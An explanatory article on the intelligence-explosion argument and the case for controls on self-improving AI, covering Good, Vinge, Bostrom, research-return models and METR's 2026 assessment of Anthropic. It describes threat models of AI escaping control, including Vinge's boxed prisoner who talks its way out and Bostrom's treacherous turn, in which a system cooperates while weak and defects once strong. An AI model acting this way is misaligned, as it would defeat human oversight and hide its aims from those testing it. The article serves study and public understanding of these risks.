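# Entering an intelligence explosion without controls on self-improving AI: the argument that humanity would be at a disadvantage

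## What is the claim, and where does it come from?

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical acceleration of progress in which artificial intelligence (AI) systems take over the research that produces better AI systems, and years of advances arrive within months or less. Mathematicians raised the possibility in the 1950s, and for decades afterwards mainly philosophers and science-fiction writers discussed it. It has since become a policy question because the companies that build the most capable AI systems now use them to write code and run experiments, and aim to automate the rest of the research.

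Some researchers argue that a society would be at a strategic disadvantage if it entered an intelligence explosion without having already built ways to observe, limit and stop it. They mean that good decisions made later could no longer secure an outcome that earlier preparation would have secured. The claim is conditional, so a person can accept it while thinking an intelligence explosion unlikely, just as an engineer can think a flood unlikely and still hold that nobody can build a levee while the water is rising.

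### Basic terms

The oldest and loosest term in this debate is the technological singularity, a hypothetical period in which technology changes too fast for people to foresee or direct. An intelligence explosion is one process that could cause such a period. This narrower term is more useful for most purposes because researchers can try to model and measure what it describes. In *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) define it as a dramatic acceleration of AI progress driven by AI itself, though they concede that turning this definition into a precise test will take more work.

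Recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems that in turn build still better ones, would drive the intelligence explosion. In the strict sense of the term, no human takes part, but an intelligence explosion does not require full automation. Progress could accelerate sharply while people still chose the research goals and AI systems did nearly everything else.

Compute is the hardware and running time that developers use to train AI systems, test ideas and run the finished systems. AI can improve through more and better compute, or through better software, which here includes algorithms, data and code. New chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction, as Chan and colleagues point out, whereas a developer can put an improved AI system to work on research almost at once. The researchers therefore focus on a software-driven intelligence explosion, which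 would come from better software alone, with no change in the stock of chips. This version is also the hardest to prepare for, because it would require no new factories and people outside the developer might notice little.

Alignment means making an AI system pursue what its developers or users intend. The term "controls" is broader and covers anything that lets people observe, limit, direct or stop self-improving AI, from technical safeguards and company rules to laws and treaties. Examples include a developer's logs of everything its AI research agents do and a regulator's legal power to suspend a training run. Other controls would still be necessary even if alignment were perfect, because a perfectly aligned system would also serve an operator who intended to seize power.

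### Three disadvantages

The word "disadvantage" covers three different situations, and arguments about preparation often slide between them.

Humanity as a whole might be at a disadvantage against the AI systems themselves, a situation known as loss of control. If the systems came to act against human intentions, and were better than people at planning, persuasion and breaking into computers, nobody could reliably correct them or switch them off.

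Society might also be at a disadvantage without anyone being hostile, because it could have too little time to respond. Even if every AI system did exactly what its operator wanted, new weapons, new kinds of cyberattack and sudden unemployment could arrive faster than legislatures, courts and health services could deal with them.

Finally, most people, companies and states might be at a disadvantage against whichever company or government leads in AI. If its AI were far better than anyone else's, it could gain economic, military or political power that its rivals and its own citizens could not resist. Humanity as a whole would not be at a disadvantage in this case, because some humans would hold that power.

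It matters which of these someone has in mind, because the remedies differ and sometimes conflict. Alignment research addresses the danger from the systems but does little about the danger from their owners. A country that paused its own AI research would gain time but might fall behind a rival. Merging all countries' efforts into one supervised project would end the race between developers, but it would also give the supervisors great power.

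### The argument

The case for preparing in advance has four premises:

1. AI progress could accelerate sharply once AI systems do the research.
2. Institutions and safety work would not speed up as much.
3. Some of the decisions that people or AI systems made in that period would be irreversible.
4. The necessary controls take longer to build than the period would last.

Therefore, a society that lacks those controls at the start is at a disadvantage.

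The first premise would be false if each improvement made the next one so much harder to find that the added AI labour could not compensate. It would also be false if research depended heavily on things that AI labour cannot multiply, such as compute for experiments or training runs that take months. Automation would then bring either a burst of progress that fades or a faster but steady pace, which institutions can plan for.

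The second premise, asymmetric acceleration, is that some activities, such as software research, would speed up much more than others, such as legislation. Either of two discoveries would undermine it. AI might turn out to help safety researchers and governments as much as it helps AI developers, by testing new models, drafting rules and monitoring other AI systems. Or AI's effects on the outside world might be slow, held up by laboratory experiments, supply chains and permits. Everyone else would then have years to react to an intelligence explosion inside data centres.

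The third premise, irreversibility, is that society could not easily recover from losing the race. It is much harder to undo the spread of an AI system that has copied itself beyond its developer's computers, or to remove a government that has automated its army and no longer needs the consent of soldiers, than to repeal a bad law or withdraw a faulty product. A paper from the research group Forethought, *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), describes a scenario in which a century of technological progress happens within a few years, and predicts a rapid succession of decisions that are hard to reverse, over matters such as new weapons of mass destruction and AI-enabled autocracy. If people could instead repair nearly every mistake afterwards, an unprepared society would suffer greater and longer harm than a prepared one, but it would not be at a strategic disadvantage in the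 sense defined above.

The fourth premise is that passing a statute, staffing an inspectorate, negotiating a treaty or solving a hard problem in alignment would take longer than the explosion and whatever warning precedes it. The premise fails if the explosion takes a decade, if clear signs appear years ahead, or if the controls that matter are simple enough to apply quickly, such as cutting the power to a handful of data centres.

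The premises support the conclusion only in combination. People would have time to recover from a sharp acceleration that did no permanent damage, and irreversible decisions made slowly are an ordinary part of politics. The conclusion also depends on an unlisted assumption, that controls designed in advance would work on AI systems nobody has yet seen and would do more good than harm. Someone who doubts this assumption can accept all four premises and still reject the conclusion.

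### Good and the docile machine

The fear that machines would take over is older than the argument about an intelligence explosion. In 1951, the mathematician Alan Turing expected that thinking machines would soon outstrip "our feeble powers" and at some stage take control, as quoted in Muehlhauser's (2012) timeline of early ideas, *AI Risk & Opportunity*. Burden, Clarke and Whittlestone start their history of research on AI and human extinction, *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline*, with him. The statistician I. J. Good later proposed a mechanism for the outcome Turing predicted.

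Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, wrote that people could put a good enough machine to work on designing a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought the result might be Utopia or the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings, which is now called the alignment problem. Good (1962) wanted there to be, sooner or later, only one such machine, under the control of the United Nations, because several might come into conflict.

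Good (1966) set out the argument in the form most often quoted, in an article that later writers usually date to 1965. He defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the intellectual activities of any human, however clever. Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines, which could design better ones still, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The weak step is from "could design a better machine" to an explosion. A machine twice as good at design gains little if the next improvement is four times as hard to find, and Good gave no reason to think that the difficulty would grow more slowly than the ability. Researchers have used economic models to study his first premise ever since they noticed this gap.

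Good concluded that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided that it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". He expected the machine to supply the method of control. That would make the fourth premise false, because nobody would have to finish the controls beforehand if the machine could produce them on request. But a machine that gives honest and usable advice about its own restraint is already docile, so some control has to come first. Good did not say where that control would come from.

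Good did not advocate delay, either. The abstract of *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* opens with the statement that human survival depends on building such a machine early. According to a Gizmodo article, people who quote Good usually leave out both this sentence and his condition that the machine be docile. Together, the two suggest that he thought humanity needed the machine soon and needed it to be obedient, but that he did not explore what would happen if it were built soon and was not obedient.

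### Vinge on initial conditions

Vernor Vinge, a mathematician and science-fiction writer, took up that possibility at a symposium that NASA's Lewis Research Center co-sponsored in March 1993. His paper, *The Coming Technological Singularity* (Vinge, 1993), described the singularity as a point at which people must discard their existing models of the world. He reasoned that intelligence sets the pace of change. Animals adapt at the speed of natural selection, while humans solve many problems thousands of times faster because they can try out possibilities in their heads. A mind that ran such simulations faster still would leave humans as far behind as humans have left other animals. Vinge said he would be surprised if greater-than-human intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030.

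Vinge thought Good understood the runaway but did not follow it to its most disturbing consequence, which is that such a machine would no more be humanity's tool than humans are the tools of rabbits. He doubted that anyone could confine it. He asked readers to imagine being locked in a house by masters who think a million times more slowly than the prisoner. A year of the prisoner's thought would take about half a minute of the masters' time, and within a few years of thinking the prisoner could find "helpful advice" that happened to open the door. Vinge thought building strict rules into the machine's mind would work no better, because the rules would make it less capable than unrestricted versions, and competition would favour those versions.

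Vinge argued that nobody could prevent the singularity if it was possible at all, and that nobody could contain its products. He thought humans could influence it only by setting the initial conditions, where even a small difference might lead to a less harmful outcome. This is the purest version of the claim that preparation must come first, because it treats everything after the start as beyond human control.

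Vinge admitted that, as with a real avalanche, the right push may not be clear beforehand. Someone who cannot predict how the snow will run has a reason to be careful about starting an avalanche, but no particular reason to prefer one push to another. The singularity's unpredictability makes preparation urgent, but it also makes good initial conditions harder to choose, so preparation is less likely to succeed. Vinge's case rests on analogies, as he said himself when describing the aftermath, and analogies cannot settle how much foresight people would have.

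### Yudkowsky, Chalmers and Bostrom

Eliezer Yudkowsky gave the argument more structure in *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk* (2008), a chapter in an academic volume on global catastrophes. In the 2006 draft, he remarked that he could find no major works on the subject to cite. He thought the greatest danger of AI was that people would conclude too early that they understood it. In his view, catastrophe would come from developers who wrongly believe they have built a friendly AI, since those who know they cannot yet build one can wait.

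To explain how slow research might end in a sudden jump, Yudkowsky used the example of the first nuclear reactor, which Enrico Fermi's team built in Chicago in 1942. The team stacked uranium and graphite at a steady pace. Whether the reaction could sustain itself depended on k, the average number of new neutrons that each neutron goes on to produce through fission. The reaction dies out if k is below 1 and grows by itself if k is above 1. Yudkowsky suggested that self-improvement might have a similar threshold, so that there would be a huge difference between an improvement that triggers 0.9994 further improvements on average and one that triggers 1.0006. In the first case, the series 1 + 0.9994 + 0.9994² + ... adds up to about 1,700 improvements, while in the second it grows without limit. An observer who watched only the steady work going in would see nothing unusual on the day the process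 crossed the threshold.

Fermi had calculated at which layer the pile would become critical, and his team had put cadmium control rods in place before it did. No one has calculated an equivalent point for AI with comparable precision. AI research also may not have a single threshold of this sort, since the analogy illustrates the possibility but gives no evidence for it.

Yudkowsky was emphatic about the fourth premise. He argued that the foundations of a safe design would take years to lay, and that nobody could invent safety at the moment of need and add it to an otherwise finished system. He added that people living through past technological revolutions had seldom had clear warning of them. He also pointed out that a plan that assumes slow growth fails catastrophically if AI improves in a jump, whereas technical work in preparation for a jump should still be useful if AI improves slowly.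 This reasoning is sound for research, which costs little. It is weaker for restrictions that delay useful technology, since the delay does harm even if the jump never comes.

His remedy was entirely technical. He wanted an AI that does not want to hurt people, and he would not have relied on regulating supercomputers, because he expected the necessary computing power to become cheap and common. Readers who now cite him in support of laws and inspections adopt his reasons for haste but propose a different remedy.

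In *The Singularity* (2010), the philosopher David Chalmers restated Good's reasoning as a series of steps that others could challenge one by one. He used AI for human-level machine intelligence, AI+ for intelligence greater than human, and AI++ for intelligence far greater than human. He argued that there will be AI, that if there is AI there will be AI+, and that if there is AI+ there will be AI++, so there will be AI++. Each step holds only "absent defeaters", where a defeater is anything that stops intelligent systems from using their abilities, such as a disaster, a loss of interest or deliberate prevention by humans.

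Chalmers allowed centuries for the conclusion to come true, so a person can accept his whole argument and still reject the first premise above, which is about a change that takes months or years. He was more cautious than Good about speed and more thorough about preparation. In the abstract of *The Singularity*, he asks how people can maximise the chances of a good outcome and which constraints they might impose on the design of AI and AI+, the two stages before AI++. These constraints have to be in place before AI++ exists, so his account already includes the order of events that the fourth premise requires, though it doesn't require them to happen quickly.

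Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought these ideas to a wide readership and gave humanity's disadvantage against AI systems its usual name, the control problem. Bostrom divided the possible solutions into capability control and motivation selection. Capability control limits what a system can do, for instance by isolating it from the internet or installing tripwires that shut it down. Motivation selection shapes the system's goals. He regarded capability control as temporary at best, because a much more intelligent system would probably find a way around it. He also considered testing unreliable, because a system with hostile aims would have reason to cooperate while it was weak and act on those aims only once it was strong, which he called the treacherous turn. He argued that people would have to solve the problem before the first superintelligence existed and build the solution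 into that system, because they might not get a second attempt. The first project to succeed, he added, might also gain a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough for one actor to dominate all others.

In *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom gave a reason to think AI would not level off near the human range. They called the human level of intelligence an evolutionary accident, a base camp on a mountain whose summit lies far above. That makes a large gap between humans and machines possible, but it has no bearing on how fast machines would improve, and Bostrom's conclusion about a single attempt depends heavily on fast improvement. If many systems improved gradually, people could learn from the failures of weak ones before they had to deal with strong ones.

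### The statement of September 2026

All these texts are about machines that did not exist at the time. Chan, Winter and their co-authors, writing in September 2026, could point to AI systems that wrote most of the code inside the companies that build them. The 22 authors include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who won the Turing Award for the neural-network research behind modern AI, and Andrew Barto, who did foundational work on reinforcement learning, the method of training by reward. Jakub Pachocki works at OpenAI, Jack Clark is a co-founder of its competitor Anthropic, and Eric Horvitz is at Microsoft. Among the others are the philosopher Hilary Greaves, the economist Anton Korinek (who lists both Anthropic and the University of Virginia as affiliations), and researchers at policy institutes.

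The list shows that concern about self-improving AI extends to people with inside knowledge of the work, though it does not make any of the four premises true. Those who work for AI companies also have conflicting interests, because their employers gain when investors believe that powerful AI is near but would be subject to the controls that the paper recommends.

Chan and colleagues expect AI systems to automate most AI research and development within a few years, and possibly all of it. They describe a loop in which better AI systems enlarge the effective research workforce, and the larger workforce produces better AI systems. If the loop led to an intelligence explosion, three dangers closely matching the three disadvantages would grow. AI capabilities might advance faster than society can steer them and adapt. Humans might lose oversight and control of the systems. Checks on power within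 and between states and companies might erode, because they work only while no actor can vastly out-think the others.

The paper contains almost all of the numbered argument. It argues that progress during an intelligence explosion would outpace normal policymaking, that legal, institutional and physical safeguards can take years to set up, and that "the window for action may close" once the explosion begins. It concludes that governments must prepare in advance. They would build the capacity for restrictions first and activate it as evidence of benefits and risks comes in, rather than impose every restriction immediately. This partly resolves Vinge's difficulty, because a society that can adjust its controls along the way has less need to guess the right initial conditions.

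They hedge some premises more than others. For the first premise, Chan and colleagues name four frictions that might slow the loop. They find that diminishing returns would probably not prevent an explosion, but they base this on limited data and simplified models. The evidence on compute is mixed. They have indirect evidence on tasks that resist automation, and no direct evidence on slow processes such as long training runs. They judged that the productivity gains from automation had not yet reached the level needed to trigger an explosion, but that newer systems were probably approaching it.

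They list reasons to doubt the other premises too. AI might become superhuman in narrow fields such as mathematics long before it became superhuman in general, which would give society more time. Experiments, supply chains and regulation might slow the effects of even a generally superhuman system. AI could speed up safety research and government, and checks on power could survive if AI technology spread to many actors. They also warn that a badly designed mechanism might let a government slow AI research everywhere except at a company it favours.

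Because so much is uncertain, the case rests mainly on the stakes and on how long preparation takes. Chan and colleagues give no probability for an intelligence explosion, but argue that a serious possibility of severe harm is enough to justify urgent work. How persuasive this is depends on how burdensome the work would be. Their first request, for standard reports on how far companies have automated their research, is much less burdensome than a limit on development, and it would produce some of the data that the first premise lacks. Most of that data now exists only inside the companies.

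## How fast could progress become once AI does the research?

I. J. Good left open whether the ability to do research would grow faster than the difficulty of the research. Once AI research is automated, progress would keep accelerating only if ability grew faster. Economists had studied this question in other industries long before AI could do any research, and most models of an intelligence explosion now use the economists' equations.

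### The feedback loop

The larger workforce that AI provides could make AI systems more efficient, so that a company can run more copies on the same chips, or more capable, so that each copy is a better researcher.

The AI research workforce could be very large from the start. Chan and colleagues estimate its size from the number of tokens, or word fragments, that AI systems can generate. OpenAI has enough computing power to generate about 10 trillion tokens a day. On a set of AI research tasks, AI systems generated about 500,000 tokens on average in runs of up to eight hours, or one working day. Dividing the first number by the second gives 20 million researchers, though this could be off by about tenfold in either direction. The leading companies now employ thousands. Chan and colleagues assume that an AI system as good as a human expert would need about as much computing power as present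 systems do. If it had to generate ten times as many tokens for each task, the workforce would be a tenth of the size.

A one-time increase in the number of researchers would speed up progress, but progress would keep accelerating only if the researchers' work enlarged their own workforce. AI researchers could do this in a way that human researchers cannot, by improving their own software. Each time it becomes twice as efficient, the same chips can run twice as many of them. Chan and colleagues calculate that after full automation, even the current rate of efficiency gains would enlarge the workforce 100-fold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

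### The returns to research effort

Researchers summarise the contest between ability and difficulty in one number, r, the returns to research effort. It is the number of times AI software doubles in efficiency each time cumulative research effort (all the research done so far) doubles. If r is 2, doubling the cumulative effort makes the software four times as efficient. If r is 0.5, the effort has to quadruple to make the software twice as efficient.

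To see why r = 1 is the threshold, suppose that AI systems do all the research, the stock of chips stays the same, and researchers are no less productive when they work in parallel. Each time the software doubles in efficiency, the workforce doubles too. But the next doubling needs 2^(1/r) times as much work as the last one, so with twice the workforce it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long.

At r = 1, the work and the workforce both double, so the pace stays the same. At r = 1.5, the next doubling needs about 1.59 times as much work, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes about 0.79 times as long. At r = 0.8, the next doubling needs about 2.38 times as much work and takes about 1.19 times as long, so progress slows even though the workforce keeps growing.

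The following table is illustrative and assumes that the first doubling takes four months. In every row, ten doublings make the software about a thousand times as efficient.

| r | Length of each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings | Pace at the end, compared with the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 1.19 | 98 months | 0.18 times |
| 1.0 | 1.00 | 40 months | the same |
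| 1.2 | 0.89 | 25 months | 3 times |
| 1.5 | 0.79 | 17 months | 10 times |
| 1.9 | 0.72 | 14 months | 27 times |

The threshold resembles the one in Yudkowsky's nuclear reactor example. But r must eventually fall below 1, as Chan and colleagues note, because software can't improve beyond physical and computational limits. Nobody knows how far away those limits are.

### Estimates of r

Ho and Whitfill (2025), in *The software intelligence explosion debate needs experiments*, estimated r from the history of computer vision, reinforcement learning and language models. They compared growth in software efficiency with growth in the number of published papers, which represented research effort. According to Chan and colleagues, the central estimates lie between 1.2 and 1.9, which would mean acceleration in all three fields. But the uncertainty is large, and only the 90% interval for language models,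 from about 1.07 to 3.21, stays above the threshold for acceleration. The intervals for the other two fields reach down to 0.38 and 0.73.

Using the averages of these estimates, Chan and colleagues calculated that progress would become ten times as fast within about a year and a half of full automation, if r stayed at those levels and no other bottleneck appeared. A year's progress at the present pace would then take about five weeks. The first doubling would take 4.5 months, and each later one would take about 76% as long as the one before.

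This is close to the row for r = 1.5 in the table, but it also depends on an assumption about how well researchers work in parallel. The equation is dA/dt = A^(1−β) × E^λ, where A is the quality of the software and E is the amount of research labour. β measures how quickly new ideas become harder to find, λ measures how much a larger workforce speeds up progress, and r is λ divided by β. After full automation, E grows in proportion to A, so the growth rate of A is proportional to A^(λ−β) and rises only if λ is greater than β.

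Chan and colleagues use 1.40 for λ and 1.01 for β, so doubling the workforce makes progress about 2.6 times as fast. Economists usually assume that λ is at most 1 because, as the philosopher Toby Ord's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (2026) explains, researchers working at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If r stayed at about 1.39, the tenfold increase would take about 23 months instead of 17 if λ were 1, and about 44 months if λ were 0.5. So even a precise estimate of r would not be enough to predict how much time society would have.

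Flaws in the data bias estimates of r in both directions. Counting papers in one field leaves out ideas that researchers borrowed from other fields. For example, language models use "residual connections", a technique that draws heavily on computer vision. Ho and Whitfill suspect that a broader count would give a higher r, because academic research probably grew more slowly than research at AI companies. But the historical gains came while compute was growing rapidly, and some improvements work well only on large systems. Chan and colleagues warn that r would be lower if compute stopped growing.

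Ho and Whitfill also tried a method that does not depend on papers. They combined the growth in OpenAI's spending on compute with the growth in its staff, giving compute about two-thirds of the weight, and compared the result with the growth in training efficiency. Their inputs imply an r of about 0.96, slightly below the threshold. Whether r is above or below the threshold therefore depends on how one measures research effort.

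### Compute for experiments

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes three uses of compute: running AI systems that do research, running experiments, and training new systems. A shortage of compute for any of these could slow progress, since a software-driven explosion would multiply the AI researchers but not the chips.

How much a shortage of compute would slow progress depends on whether more thinking can make up for fewer experiments. Good researchers might learn as much from a few well-chosen experiments as worse ones learn from many, in which case labour and compute are substitutes. But if every promising idea eventually needs an expensive test, labour and compute are complements, and millions of AI researchers would spend most of their time waiting for compute.

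Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, measured how easily compute and research staff can replace each other. Their measure, the elasticity of substitution (σ), is the percentage by which a company's ratio of compute to staff rises when staff become 1% more expensive relative to compute. If σ is above 1, the two are substitutes, and an explosion is possible as long as the returns to research are high enough. If σ is below 1, an explosion requires software ideas to become easier to find as software improves. Whitfill and Wu consider this implausible because human researchers alone could then cause an explosion.

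Whitfill and Wu estimated σ from 27 annual observations of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, and got opposite answers from two versions of their model. In the version that counts raw compute, σ is 2.58. Compute became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought much more of it per employee, which suggests that compute and labour are substitutes. But the largest models were growing, so a near-full-scale experiment required more compute every year. When they counted these experiments instead of raw compute, σ fell to −0.10. A negative σ is impossible in their model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers add nothing without extra experiments.

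Neither estimate is reliable enough to settle the matter. Whitfill and Wu had no direct data on research compute, so they assumed that every company always used a third as much compute for research as for training, a ratio they took from a press report about OpenAI's spending in 2024. They point out that the second estimate in particular could be badly wrong, because a fixed ratio implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed.

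In an intermediate case, extra labour always helps but helps less when compute stays fixed. Ho and Whitfill calculate that this would divide r by about three. Their central estimates from paper counts would then fall from 1.2–1.9 to 0.4–0.6, and progress would slow after automation instead of accelerating.

Even with a compute bottleneck, software progress could still speed up greatly. Davidson (2025), in *Will compute bottlenecks prevent a software intelligence explosion?*, examined a standard formula in which compute and labour are mild complements, with σ at about 0.83. In that formula, unlimited superintelligent AI researchers would make software progress about 30 times as fast. A year's progress would take about 12 days, which most people would call an intelligence explosion, although the pace could rise no further. But this limit depends heavily on σ. With equal weights on labour and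 compute, a σ of 0.1 allows a speed-up of only about 8%.

The size of the necessary experiments therefore matters for a software explosion. In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?* (2025), Josephson summarises research by his team at the University of Chicago and writes that the algorithms that most improve large systems also take the most compute to find and test. Chan and colleagues reply that researchers can already predict some results for large systems from very small ones, and that AI researchers might find better ways to do this. Ho and Whitfill propose to test this directly by giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and comparing how much they discover. The results would be more informative than another model fitted to the same historical data.

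### Data and tasks that resist automation

AI systems also need data to learn from. Chan and colleagues cite a forecast that after 2028 the supply of internet data will grow too slowly to support even the current rate of progress. People may also struggle to write useful examples for systems that are more capable than they are. In mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers, developers have partly avoided this problem by letting AI systems learn from their own attempts.

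This method suits AI research because an AI system can change a training program, run it and measure the result. It is less suited to biology, where feedback comes from slow and expensive experiments. A shortage of data might therefore limit the resulting systems' abilities more than it slowed the self-improvement loop. Ord similarly argues that even with unlimited compute, current methods might not produce systems that excel in fields where no algorithm can judge the quality of an answer.

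Any part of AI research that still required people would also limit progress more as everything else sped up. Suppose a project takes 100 days, and 10 of those days are work that only people can do. Even if AI did the rest instantly, the project would still take 10 days, so it could go at most ten times faster, however many AI systems worked on it.

More copies of the same AI system would not remove this obstacle. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) models two separate effects of better technology: AI systems do more research with each unit of compute, and the share of tasks that only people can do shrinks. Because the tasks are complements, the tasks left to people would limit an acceleration that relied only on efficiency.

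Most estimates of r, however, concern efficiency. Ord says that such models describe a "labour explosion" and leave out growth in intelligence. Ho and Whitfill say that infinitely many copies of GPT-2, a weak language model from 2019, would probably have little effect on the world. Leaving out growth in intelligence could make the forecasts too high or too low. Ord regards a labour explosion as roughly the minimum, since AI systems could also work on making themselves more intelligent, and one brilliant researcher may achieve things that no number of mediocre ones could.

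*When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin and colleagues, 2026) models hardware and the wider economy as well as software. Progress in one area of research helps the others, and higher economic output pays for more research. In a simple simulation where all software research and 5% of research in other sectors are automated, growth becomes infinite within six years. In the model, tasks that are hard to automate do not prevent this as long as automation advances quickly enough. But nobody has good data on which tasks will remain hard to automate, so the result shows only that an explosion could happen despite them.

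Hardware also matters if the software loop turns out to be too weak to keep progress accelerating. Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* gives a judgement-based probability of about 50% that better software alone would keep progress accelerating. The corresponding estimates are about 65% for better chip technology alone and about 80% for producing more chips.

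### Training runs and the shape of an explosion

A new AI system cannot help build its successor until its developer has trained it, which may take three months or more. Ord calls the time for one cycle of this feedback loop the "generation time". He thinks researchers have neglected it because the usual equations treat progress as continuous, as if every small improvement sped up research immediately.

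In the equations behind the table, when r = 1.5, the doublings shorten so quickly that an infinite number of them would fit into about 19 months. Ord calls this singular growth, because the curve rises towards infinity at a definite date. He doubts that anyone in the field expects this to literally happen, but a model with such a date predicts extremely rapid progress just before it.

Ord proves that singular growth is impossible unless the generation time approaches zero quickly enough. He illustrates this with a model that the computer scientist Ray Solomonoff published in 1985, in which AI researchers run on the chips they improve. If computing speed first doubles after two years, the researchers then work twice as fast, so the next doubling takes one year, the one after that six months, and so on. However many doublings follow, the total time never exceeds four years. But if each round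 had to take at least three months, there could be at most four rounds in a year, and a finite number of finite improvements cannot add up to infinity.

Growth could still be faster than exponential without being singular. Ord considers this more likely and describes one plausible course. At first, AI improves at an exponential rate that depends on human researchers. As AI systems take over the work, the generation time falls and the growth rate rises. Once the generation time can't fall any further, growth becomes exponential again, at a much higher rate. Finally, progress levels off as the systems approach some limit, which might be far below the greatest possible intelligence.

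The speed of the middle of this process would depend on how much of the loop developers can shorten. They can repeatedly improve a finished model with further training instead of starting from scratch. AI systems can take just seconds to redesign a scaffold, the software that gives a model its tools and instructions. Ord expects such quick methods to stop producing improvements unless the underlying model improves too. More efficient training would also shorten the loop, but there is no direct evidence of how much any of these methods could achieve.

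A very large workforce would also need ways to divide its work. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* argues that, in the past, a lack of researchers and money usually held back technology more than difficulty coordinating them. Automation could reverse this by increasing research labour faster than anyone learned to use it. Some discoveries also must come in sequence. Ho and Whitfill observe that even infinitely many copies of an outstanding AI researcher could not make infinite progress in five minutes, though the standard equations imply that they could.

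These limits make endless acceleration unlikely, but they are weaker evidence against a dangerous acceleration. If automation made AI progress ten times as fast and the pace then stayed constant, a decade of progress would take only a year. Ord therefore warns against concluding that AI research will move at a manageable speed just because singular growth is difficult. The premise that AI progress could accelerate sharply requires only a large increase in pace, which could happen even with r below 1 if the increase came all at once and took several years to fade.

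### The sceptics

The philosopher David Thorstad argues against the idea of an intelligence explosion in *Against the singularity hypothesis* (2024). He argues that an explosion requires accelerating growth to continue for a long time, and that Chalmers and Bostrom gave too little evidence for such a strong assumption. He expects good ideas to become harder to find, bottlenecks to slow progress, and physical limits to stop it. He also doubts that intelligence grows in proportion to the resources behind it, because in games such as chess, exponential growth in computing power has produced only linear gains in ratings.

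Some of this can be answered with the models. Ideas become harder to find in every row of the table above, including the rows where progress accelerates, so greater difficulty alone does not rule out an explosion. Ord shows that the evidence from chess depends on the scale, because ratings are logarithms of playing strength. A player whose rating rises steadily is improving exponentially in the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Thorstad's complaint about evidence has held up better, because the intervals for r are wide and we cannot tell from historical data whether a high r would last through ten or twenty doublings.

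Ramez Naam, a technologist and science-fiction writer, has illustrated the argument from diminishing returns by supposing that the difficulty of designing a mind increases with the square of its intelligence. A designer who is twice as capable can then design a mind only about 1.4 times as intelligent, which is 70% of the designer's own level. On that assumption, self-improvement fails at the first step. But the calculation also assumes that each designer starts from nothing, whereas an AI system could start from its own working design and would only have to find the next improvement. The estimates of r are an attempt to replace Naam's assumption about difficulty with data.

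In Interconnects' *State of play of AI progress*, Nathan Lambert doubts that AI will become intelligent enough in any one field to transform it. He expects it to become more reliable at a wide range of tasks. He thinks AI could be far better than people at writing code and finding bugs while software development remained subject to much the same constraints. This objection would be strong if AI could do only the coding, but weaker if it could also choose which experiments to run. Chan and colleagues cite research in which AI systems sometimes outperformed experts at predicting which ideas would work.

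In *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence*, Luuk (2026) argues that experiments take a minimum amount of time, however intelligent the researcher is. Physicists predicted the Higgs boson in 1964 but could not confirm it existed until 2012. In Luuk's simulation, an agent makes discoveries by testing hypotheses one at a time. A more intelligent agent is more likely to choose the best hypothesis, but each test takes a fixed amount of time. Even an agent that always chose the best hypothesis needed 902 units of time to finish when tests were slow, compared with 9.4 when they were 100 times as fast.

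Luuk also finds that greater intelligence helps least when the problem is easy, because even a poor researcher soon succeeds if most hypotheses are worth testing. When few are, a good researcher saves much more time but still has to wait for the necessary tests. In his simulation, an agent that deliberately picks the best hypothesis 90% of the time can be at most nine times as fast as one that does so 10% of the time. This limit follows from how he defines intelligence, though. His agents can't invent a more informative experiment or run a thousand experiments at once.

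Luuk accepts that his argument is weaker for purely digital work, where tests can be very fast. AI research is mostly digital, and the relevant delays are training runs and large computing experiments. Delays in laboratories and factories would come later, when people or AI systems tried to turn the new intelligence into medicines, weapons or machines. Luuk also calls a takeoff fast only if it takes between a few minutes and a couple of weeks, so he would count an acceleration that took a year and a half as slow.

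## Is AI already speeding up its own development?

Models of an intelligence explosion describe what might happen after AI systems take over most of AI research. Companies hold most of the evidence about how far they have already gone in that direction, and outsiders have known little beyond what the companies chose to publish. The most detailed outside study is of Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. Model Evaluation and Threat Research (METR), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, that evaluates AI systems, conducted it between August and October 2026.

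### METR's assessment of Anthropic

The result, METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), appeared on 5 November. Over 11 weeks, METR saw test scores for unreleased models, figures on training compute and algorithmic efficiency, staff numbers, spending on AI agents, and internal surveys. It also interviewed about 15 key staff. Anthropic withheld a few things it considered too sensitive, and the interviews left out some topics for the same reason. According to NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, METR relies on donations and takes no payment for such work. But AI companies give it access to their models, which it also uses for its own research.

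METR's main published measure is Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores on many standard tests into a single scale. The scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Based partly on evidence it could not publish, METR thinks Anthropic is now improving its models at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it did between March 2024 and October 2025, but would not be surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times.

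METR, which had figures for the compute used in many kinds of training, is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. Anthropic did use more compute, which is the simplest explanation, but its compute was also growing before October 2025, and the earlier rate of progress already reflects that growth. Compute could explain the acceleration only if it had begun to grow faster.

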